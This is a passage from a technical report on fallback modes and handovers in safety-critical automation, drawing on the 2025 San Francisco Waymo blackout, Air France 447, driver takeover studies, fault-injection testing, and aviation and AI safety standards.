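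It is harder to show that the service will leave a mode in time. A classifier can stop an answer before it begins, which is early enough, or partway through, when the user has already read text that the service can't take back. A late switch is then like the shuttle that brakes with too little road. The 99% figure concerns one known technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. Attackers also look for the cases that the classifier misses, so a low miss rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how well it will work against them.

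Anthropic has published careful rules about what to keep and what to drop when switching models. These rules make a text conversation fairly safe to hand over, but they don't show that an agent switched mid-task will finish the job correctly. A developer has to test that with the actual task and tools.

Such tests are more useful if the fallback stays the same. Under the default setting, Anthropic can change the recommended model without the developer doing anything, which in effect updates the switching logic from outside. The developer can instead name up to three permitted fallback models and test the application on each. The developer then gives up Anthropic's choice of model by category, but knows which models may answer.

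## Handing control or decisions to people

Claude Code can pause and let its user decide whether to switch models, and the yard shuttle can call its remote operator. But people serving as a fallback can handle only a few requests at once, may be looking elsewhere when one arrives, and need time to understand a situation before they act. A designer who records how much processor time each mode needs should also record how much of the operator's time it needs.

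### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it may go, and it waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area for some time between noon and 11 PM. The timeline below combines the filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and the mayor's text messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

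| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 PM | Some signals are already dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their normal volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 PM | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:46 PM | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
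| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day |

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which the commission defines as stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

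Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some cars were stuck in congestion or behind other vehicles, and it isn't always possible to tell whether a car needed help without reviewing the stop by hand. The filing doesn't include the number of cars that were waiting for an agent or how long they waited. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of those crossings would have been completed without a long stop.

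The city's figures give a better idea of how much disruption the remaining cases caused. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units, and in seven incidents Waymo cars blocked buses or other public transport. SFMTA thinks these numbers are too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also admits it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

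The 96% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a car that drove on after forty minutes counts the same as one that drove on after two.

In its summary of a hearing on the blackout, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than vehicles. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing.

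### How a fleet overwhelms its operators

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 vehicles each send two help requests an hour, or 1,600 in total. Twenty agents who take 30 seconds per request can handle 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute, which leaves a third of their capacity spare.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each vehicle sends six requests an hour. Requests now arrive at 80 a minute, and the queue grows by 40 a minute. After five minutes, 200 requests are waiting and a new one waits five minutes, although the agents are working as fast as before.

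This slightly overstates the problem, because a waiting vehicle stops asking. If W vehicles are waiting, the others make 6 × (800 − W) requests an hour, and the agents clear 2,400. Starting from an empty queue, the number waiting after t hours is

W = 400 × (1 − e^(−6t)).

That gives about 157 vehicles after five minutes instead of 200. The queue levels off at 400, with half the fleet standing still and each new request waiting ten minutes.

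Delays on real streets can be worse than the formula predicts, because a stopped car can block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. He also speculated that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral well beyond what the shortage of agents would explain. Answering requests in order of arrival is one example of poor handling, because the car at the front of a jam may have been the last to request help.

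This overload is very hard to predict from ordinary days. If the 800 vehicles needed help independently of one another, about 133 requests would arrive in a normal five-minute period, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 35. The agents can clear 200, but 400 arrive during the blackout because all the vehicles have the same problem at once. Staffing based on past averages doesn't allow for a single cause sending a whole fleet into its fallback together.

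A bad map, a faulty software update or a large crowd could have the same effect. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes around the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks couldn't get through the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. Retrieval crews are thus another shared fallback that vehicles may have to queue for.

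In the example, the operator could stop the queue from growing by doubling the number of agents, taking half the vehicles off the road, or having each vehicle send requests half as often. Extra agents would sit idle on most days. Removing vehicles works only if it starts early, because after 55 minutes (roughly the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension of service) the queue in the example has almost reached its maximum.

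### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they ask less often. Both measures fit the arithmetic, but the second removes a human check, so it needs evidence that the cars cross safely without it. The filing contains only the general statement that the cars recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases.

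Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to its current scale. A rule that works for 50 cars can fail for 800, even if the cars themselves are unchanged. Fleet size should therefore be one of the conditions on a mode's guarantee.

California has since tightened its rules, though not only because of the blackout. The public comment period on these rules opened in April 2025, eight months before the blackout, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced changes including standards for remote staff and new reporting on immobilised vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and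 direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

Another law takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it will require companies to send technicians immediately after a crash or an official request, tell cities at once about fleetwide failures that could endanger traffic, and have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Legal 500 adds that a company can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes.

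The requirement about remote sessions comes closest to addressing the cause of the December jam, but extra communications capacity doesn't help if nobody is free to answer. CalMatters' summary lists no minimum number of agents and no limit on how long a car may wait for one. Outsiders can't easily check staffing either. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned the robotaxi companies, reports that they refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

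San Francisco had asked the commission to go further by requiring emergency plans that scale with fleet size and having companies test them in exercises with the city. The commission's staff asked Waymo in May 2026 about its procedures during major disruptions. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the answer responsive and approved Waymo's expansion in August. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. That seems fair, because an earthquake could also cut the radio links the agents work through.

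### Air France 447

Having enough people doesn't help if they can't understand what the machine hands them. The standard example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

At about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

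The aircraft was still flyable, and the speed readings became valid again after about a minute. Pilots have a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is essentially to set a known pitch and thrust, but the crew did not apply it and never identified the stall. The pilot mostly kept pulling back, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

One of the co-pilots had read the alternate-law message aloud within seconds, but the crew did not act on what it meant, so displaying the new mode was not enough. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there.

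The stall warning was misleading at times. The system rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. He could easily have taken this as a sign he was making things worse.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases after long periods without practice. On flight 447 the handover was even harder because the failure that caused it also took away the information the pilots needed.

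### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, or misunderstands what the current mode does. The person may then take actions that would make sense in a different mode.

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in 2013, and three passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot thought the automatic throttle would maintain the aircraft's speed, but his earlier inputs had put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the engines at idle. No fault alarm could have alerted him, because nothing had failed.

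In a 2007 experiment on how pilots keep track of modes, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of twenty airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed modes on its own. Some who did look at the display didn't work out how the mode would affect the aircraft's behaviour.

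Better training can help with that, but some design features also make confusion more likely. Nancy Leveson and colleagues listed several in 1997. One is an indirect mode change, which occurs without an instruction from the operator. Others are controls that do different things in different modes, and actions with unintended side effects. Automatic switching schemes depend on indirect mode changes, so their designers can't simply avoid them.

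The yard shuttle has this problem too. It drives at up to 2 m/s in both reduced speed and route following, so the two modes look the same from the office. Suppose a shuttle halts behind a pallet. An operator who thinks it is in reduced speed expects it to steer around the pallet in a moment. If it is in route following instead, it will wait five minutes and then call for help. A label on the screen would help, and "route following: will not pass obstacles" would be more useful than "mode 3".

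Designers can search for such traps before anyone uses the system. John Rushby described a method in 2002 that takes two small models, one of how the system changes modes and one of how the operator thinks it does. A program tries every sequence of events to find one after which the two models no longer match. Applied to an MD-88 airliner's autopilot, the method found a sequence in which the aircraft climbs past its assigned altitude while the pilot expects it to level off, as happened to a real crew. The search finds only confusions that follow from the assumed mental model, so someone first has to find out what operators believe.

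### How long drivers take to respond

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeover times in a 2017 simulator study with 26 drivers. The car drove itself at 70 mph and prompted the driver to take over when no emergency required a quick response.

| What the driver was doing | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching the car drive | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.7 s |
| Occupied with another task | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

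At 70 mph, a car covers about 140 m in 4.6 seconds and 800 m in 25.7 seconds. A scheme designed around the median would give half the drivers too little time.

A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with less time reacted sooner but took over less well.

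Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over control. Simulators may overstate how well drivers perform, because people in an experiment expect something to happen, while someone who has used the system for a year without incident probably doesn't.

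### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. In countries that apply the regulation, national approval authorities check each type of car against it before the manufacturer can sell that type with such a system. The first version, which took effect in 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes.

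When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a warning called a transition demand. It must keep driving in the meantime and intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. Normally the manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, and the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once.

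The system also has to check beforehand that the driver is available to take over. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds.

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand must come at least 524 m ahead.

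Ten seconds is enough for the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but not for the slowest. Regulation 157 handles this by requiring that the car be able to stop without the driver. The Waymo cars at dark signals had no comparable fallback and waited until an agent answered. But the regulation doesn't solve the problem of shared causes. If fog makes a hundred cars on the same motorway issue transition demands, those whose drivers don't respond may stop in live lanes at about the same time.

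### When a system must not count on a person

A person can't be the fallback if the danger arrives before a slow but realistic response would. A shuttle travelling at 6 m/s reaches a forklift 14 m ahead in 2.3 seconds. In the 4.6 seconds an operator might need to react, the shuttle would cover more than 27 m, so its controlled stop has to work without the operator.

The same applies if the event that calls for a person could also cut off that person's information or connection, as a power failure can, or could affect more vehicles at once than the staff can handle. Designers should also be wary of relying on a skill that the person hasn't practised recently. Regular simulator sessions can help with lack of practice, but they don't help when the forklift acts faster than a person can respond.

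Smith makes a similar distinction for driverless cars. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person. He writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance in a way a human driver would not.

People are better suited to deciding whether a system may leave a safe state, because that decision can usually wait. An inspector can check the shuttle before it switches back to its planner, and a remote operator could have kept the Cruise car still after its collision. The designer still has to specify what happens if nobody answers. A shuttle halted in a quiet lane can stay where it is, but a robotaxi in the middle of a junction can't, so it should request confirmation while it still has room to pull over, and pull over if none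 arrives in time.

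## Testing the switching and getting it approved

A robotaxi that pulls over when no remote agent answers is safer than one that waits in a junction, provided that it does pull over. Testing this requires someone to keep the agents silent on purpose and watch the car. Most tests of switching likewise have to create situations that ordinary driving rarely produces. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, since a mistake found on paper costs less to fix than one found while testing a real forklift.

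### Checking the transition graph

A model checker is a program that checks every state a model can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. For the yard shuttle, the model must include which of the four modes is active, whether each of five subsystems works (cameras, lidar, positioning, planner, brakes), and whether the speed is above 2 m/s. That makes 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 combinations. Timers and half-finished changeovers multiply the number, but a laptop can still check them all.

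The designer then states the rules, for example:

- Every combination permits at least one mode.
- The shuttle never enters route following above 2 m/s.
- No series of failures and recovered parts makes it switch back and forth without end.
- A failure that occurs during a changeover still has its full effect.

The first rule fails because the controlled stop needs brakes. The designer either adds a mode, such as the spring brake, or documents that the scheme doesn't cover brake failure and shows that brake failure is rare enough.

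The last rule catches subtler mistakes. Suppose a programmer made the switching logic ignore new triggers during a changeover, so that one fault couldn't start two changeovers. The planner fails, the shuttle brakes from 6 to 2 m/s, and the lidar fails just before the route follower takes over. The logic ignores the second failure and completes the changeover, so the shuttle follows its line unable to detect what is on it. Testers could drive for months without the lidar failing at that moment, but a model checker would list the events that lead to this outcome. It would also find the session that ends up on a model with no biology fallback if it were run on the Claude Code routes.

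Switching back to the planner needs its own rule. For systems that switch back, Slagel and colleagues added a fourth proof, which must show that the condition for using the advanced controller holds whenever the condition for staying in the fallback ends. They also gave a way to prove that the fallback can restore that condition after it is lost, but this establishes only that some run of the system does so, not that every run does. A shuttle could satisfy this second result and still spend most afternoons stuck in route following, so the designer has to measure how often it returns to the planner.

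### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording the response. In simulation, a team can test the shuttle with every combination of 12 kinds of fault, 4 modes, 3 speeds in each mode and 20 moments within the 100 ms control cycle. That takes 2,880 runs, or 24 hours of simulated driving at 30 seconds per run.

Testing at twenty moments can be justified because the timing of a fault can matter a great deal. Lukić and colleagues, whose simulated avionics lost one braking execution in 5,000, explain that a fault late in a partition's time slot wastes more processing time than an early one, because the system throws away the work already done in that slot. Their first campaign modelled five applications, from flight control to maintenance, and made three of them fail at random times during a single ten-second run. The second campaign was also a single run. Two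 runs can show that the mechanism works, but not which moment is worst for a fault. In the first campaign, the switching logic could also replace each failed partition only once and had no response if the spare failed too. The team had yet to test on the real hardware.

Injecting faults at random can also be a poor way to find the dangerous ones, because at most moments on the road a fault is unlikely to cause harm. On an empty motorway, for example, the next command usually replaces a corrupted throttle command before it does any harm. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two industrial driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. They built a statistical model of how an error in one part of the software spreads to the car's motion, used it to predict which faults would remove the car's safety margin in which situations,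 and concentrated on those. This found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random injection had found none.

A month of random fault injection without a collision tells a team less than it may think. But a targeted campaign can't give a failure rate, because the testers chose difficult cases. The shuttle needs both kinds of test, recorded separately.

Hardware tests then repeat the runs in which the simulated shuttle had the least room to spare. Engineers unplug the lidar, tape over a lens, corrupt the planner's weights, or slow the computer with a second program while the shuttle faces a foam forklift. These runs also test the simulator. If the brakes engage later on the real shuttle than in the simulation, the team has to correct the simulator and repeat the whole set.

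Flight-testing a learned controller doesn't necessarily test its fallback. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights with learned agents. Some flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This reflects well on the agents but provides almost no evidence about how well a takeover would work. A campaign designed to test takeovers would have included a forced one on every flight, sometimes with the aircraft in an awkward attitude.

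### Overload and second failures

For the load tests, the team adds moving objects until the shuttle slows down, holds the number there, and then raises it further. To test whether the gap between the entry and exit thresholds is wide enough, the team keeps the load for ten minutes at the level where the planner needs about 70 ms. To test whether the slower mode can also become overloaded, they raise the number of objects from 60 to 120.

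The shuttle should recover after the crowd leaves, but it may not. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied systems that stay overloaded after the extra demand ends, because the overload itself creates work. The usual example is a program that resends every request that timed out. They traced at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to failures of this kind. A yard could have the same problem if every halted shuttle repeated its call to the operator once a minute, and a load test that ended at the peak would miss it.

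Next, the testers disrupt a changeover. A changeover has five steps, and the testers try four events at each one: the lidar fails, the power dips, the first fault clears, or the operator gives a new command. The shuttle has to end each of these 20 cases in a mode whose conditions hold. The programmer's mistake above would show up here if the model checker had not already found it.

### Rehearsals in service

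Rarely used modes tend to deteriorate without anyone noticing. Brakes wear, operators forget the procedure, and a software update breaks a mode that nobody has run in months. A controlled stop at the start of every shift tests the simplest of these modes.

Facebook has gone much further with its datacentres. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza et al., 2018) describes drain tests, in which engineers move all the live traffic out of a working datacentre and then bring it back. The tests exercise the same software that Facebook used in over 100 real outages over more than four years. Only some of the confidence gained from these tests carries over to vehicles, because an operator who sees a drain test going wrong can stop it and send the traffic back. The shuttle fleet would need a milder version, such as putting one shuttle at a time into route following for an hour. If the operators don't know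 which shuttle it is, the exercise also tests whether they notice the mode.

### What to record

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Detection delay | From the start of the fault to the trigger |
| Changeover time | From the trigger to the new mode's first confirmed command |
| Missed switches | Share of faults that should have caused a switch and didn't |
| Needless switches | Switches without a real cause, per hour of driving |
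| Time in each mode | Hours in the mode and number of entries |

The slowest run matters more than the average. In the forklift example, the shuttle had about 0.83 seconds to detect the problem and engage the brakes, so a set of runs that averages 0.4 seconds still fails for that situation if one run takes 0.9 seconds.

The first and third measures are available only from tests, because in service nobody knows exactly when a planner started to go wrong, and a missed switch that does no harm is not logged. Operators can recover a few of these cases by replaying recordings of near misses through the switching logic. Needless switches and time in each mode mean little until the shuttle is doing real work, because a test yard lacks real mud and traffic.

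The recorder should not run on the shuttle's only computer, or the log will end just when it becomes interesting.

### An assurance case for the shuttle

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence, so an assessor can see which evidence supports each part of the argument. The shuttle's top claim might be that it injures people less than twice per million hours of driving in the fenced yard at up to 6 m/s. Three sub-claims support this claim.

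| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each mode is safe under its conditions | Braking proof, track tests with a full load on wet concrete, review of the written rules, driving hours for the planner | A surface or load that nobody tested |
| The shuttle leaves a mode in time | Proof of the one-step test, 460 injected planner mistakes without a miss, recorded detection delays | An obstacle that neither the planner nor the monitor sees |
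| Changeovers are safe | Model-checked graph, response-time analysis, the 20 second-failure cases | Two faults with a common cause that the cases don't include |

With the invented figures from the discussion of thresholds, a monitor that misses 1% of the planner's dangerous mistakes allows one injury per million hours, and needless stops add 0.36. Failures of the controlled stop itself, at one in 100,000 takeovers, add about 0.001. The total of 1.36 is within the claim. At that rate, a fleet of 100 shuttles that each drive 2,000 hours a year would have an injury about every three and a half years. Someone with authority over the site has to decide whether that is acceptable.

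The 1% miss rate is the weakest assumption. By the failure-free formula, about 460 injected mistakes without a miss support that figure at 99% confidence, but only if the injected mistakes resemble the real ones. Engineers inject the mistakes they can think of, and they will probably run most of the tests with a fault-free lidar and an obstacle that reflects its light, which leaves out cases like the matt black forklift. If the monitor actually missed 5% of mistakes, the total would be 5.36 injuries per million hours, or roughly one every eleven months for the fleet.

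Another thousand fault injections of the same kind would not reveal this. Giving the monitor its own radar would probably help more, because the planner and the monitor would then be less likely to miss the same obstacle. More track tests of the brakes would not make the safety case much stronger.

### What runtime assurance standards accept

The aviation standard closest to the shuttle's design is ASTM International's F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or have not been assured. It also covers off-the-shelf functions not developed to aerospace standards. The shuttle's planner could be such a function.

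ASTM still requires the rest of the system, meaning runtime assurance components such as the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, to reach the level of design assurance that the safety assessment sets for them. The standard also has requirements for finding the safe boundaries and for showing that the monitor covers the hazards. For the shuttle, most of the applicant's effort would therefore go into the second sub-claim.

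The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only drones. It was meant to serve as a means of compliance, an agreed way for applicants to show an authority that a design meets the rules. The paper explaining the revision is by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from a university, a German research centre, Boeing, a small autonomy company and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An FAA engineer's involvement suggests interest but isn't the FAA's approval, and an applicant still has to get the authority to accept the standard for a particular aircraft.

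DO-297, the guidance for modular avionics, divides approval into six tasks: accepting a module, accepting an application, accepting the whole avionics system, accepting its installation in the aircraft, changing accepted parts, and reusing them. This suits a system with several configurations because the applicant doesn't have to get every module accepted again for each one. But accepting two applications separately doesn't establish that they work together.

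Lukić and colleagues read DO-297 as supporting reconfiguration in general. They quote a passage under which configuration data may "activate or deactivate modules, resources, or functions". Its example is software that a manufacturer adapts to several aircraft configurations by selecting options, which sounds more like a choice made on the ground. Their reading therefore seems fair for selection on the ground, as in DIANA, but rather optimistic for switching in flight.

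They also cite ARP4761, the companion guidance on safety assessment, which is more explicit about the danger. Under this guidance, analysts who study multiple failures should include protective and reconfiguration mechanisms that don't work when needed. A failed switching mechanism is easy to miss in normal operation because it isn't used until something else breaks.

### IEC 61508 and AI in safety functions

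Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Part 3 covers software and has tables that give a recommendation for each technique at each level. Discussions of mode switching tend to conflate two things that the 2010 edition treats very differently.

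| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graceful degradation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Fault correction by AI | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Graceful degradation here means giving priority to the more critical functions and dropping the others when resources run short. Dropping the shuttle's plan refinement during an overload is an example. Dynamic reconfiguration means detecting a failed resource and remapping the system's functions onto what is left, such as moving the route follower from a failed computer to a spare one. SCARLETT planned to do this with avionics applications.

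The switch from planner to route follower lies somewhere in between. If both programs always stay on the same computer and the switching logic only selects which one steers, an applicant can reasonably call the switch graceful degradation. That is harder to argue if the switch loads software or reassigns processors. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to document the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The assessor might accept a fixed list of tested configurations, but would be much harder to persuade if the system generates configurations itself.

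The third row concerns AI that corrects faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses a separate question, whether a safety function may contain a learned component. It contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it, but it classifies cases on two scales. The first is how the system uses the AI, ranging from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that has no influence on safety. The second is how well existing methods fit the technology. Developers may be able to apply existing safety standards in full, may be able to fill the gaps with other identified methods, or may have no adequate set of methods.

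The report also discusses switching from an AI component to a backup when a detector finds a problem, and using a supervision function to keep the AI within safe limits. Under this scheme, the shuttle's planner can stay outside the safety function, because it affects safety only indirectly, through how often it triggers the monitor and the brakes. This holds as long as the monitor relies on lidar and written rules. If the monitor used a neural network to recognise pedestrians, that network would be making decisions inside the safety function, and the easy classification would no longer apply.

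ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the 2024 report, was still in draft in 2025. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it would give assessors requirements, which the 2024 report does not.

### Aviation's rules for learned components in late 2026

Applicants can already get some learned components through conventional aviation processes. *DO-178C*, the current version of the airborne software standard, and its companions are written for development in phases that each end with a document, which fits poorly with repeated training on new data. But according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have shown compatibility up to level C for selected applications such as classifying runway signs. Level C covers software whose failure would be serious but neither hazardous nor catastrophic. The same paper cites a review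 that found no single method sufficient at all levels, because formal proof, runtime monitoring and restrictions on the architecture each meet only some of the objectives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

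The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is furthest along with new rules, but they remain proposals.

| Document | Status |
| --- | --- |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposal for rules on AI | Published in November 2025, comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses outstanding in September |
| Second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026, not yet published in September |
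| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| ARP6983/ED-324, the joint industry standard | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

EASA's first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight, which EASA calls levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, for later. A pilot's assistant that learned from labelled examples could therefore fall within the proposal. A planner like the shuttle's, with nobody on board and one operator for several vehicles, would be closer to level 3, "advanced automation". The rover's network in Neural Simplex, which improved through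 penalties while it drove, would fall outside the proposal because of both its level of automation and its use of reinforcement learning.

The concept paper starts to fill that gap. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. It is guidance for discussion, not a rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September, reports that responses to comments on the first proposal were still pending and that the second proposal would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

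EASA's likely questions to an applicant are clearer than the timing of its rules. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking what the system should not be used for, whether the validation covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance after deployment, among other questions. It also asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and remarks that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." A designer who has kept the records described above could answer most of these questions. An earlier issue of the concept paper, from 2024, has a chapter on mitigating the safety risk that remains when learning assurance and explanations are insufficient. The chapter anticipates monitoring the AI's output and recovering through a conventional backup. EASA thus seems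 to treat switching as an addition to evidence about the learned component, whereas under F3269 switching can replace some of that evidence.

The joint standard should supply the engineering detail. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, began work on it in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. One copy of the committee's web page gives a target of the end of 2025, and a later copy gives the end of 2026. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), published in August, still cites the consultation draft.

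The draft standard's title has narrowed from products "implementing AI" to systems "implemented with machine learning". An applicant in late 2026 can use the draft to plan the work but can't yet claim compliance with a published standard. It is safer to agree the approach with the authority before collecting evidence, since any of these documents may still change.

### Changes described in advance

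Two laws let a developer describe a change at the time of approval and make it later without applying again. Neither deals mainly with pre-certified modes, though both appear to suit them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system and its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements after the change.

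For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. Modes that pass this way comply with the law but are only pre-evaluated in the terms used here. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Its requirements reach them through their own sectors' rules, which is the reason EASA gives for its first proposal.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since July postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, there is little practice to show how detailed an advance description has to be.

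The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with its version, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into the law on medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices followed two years later. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users.
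3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another.

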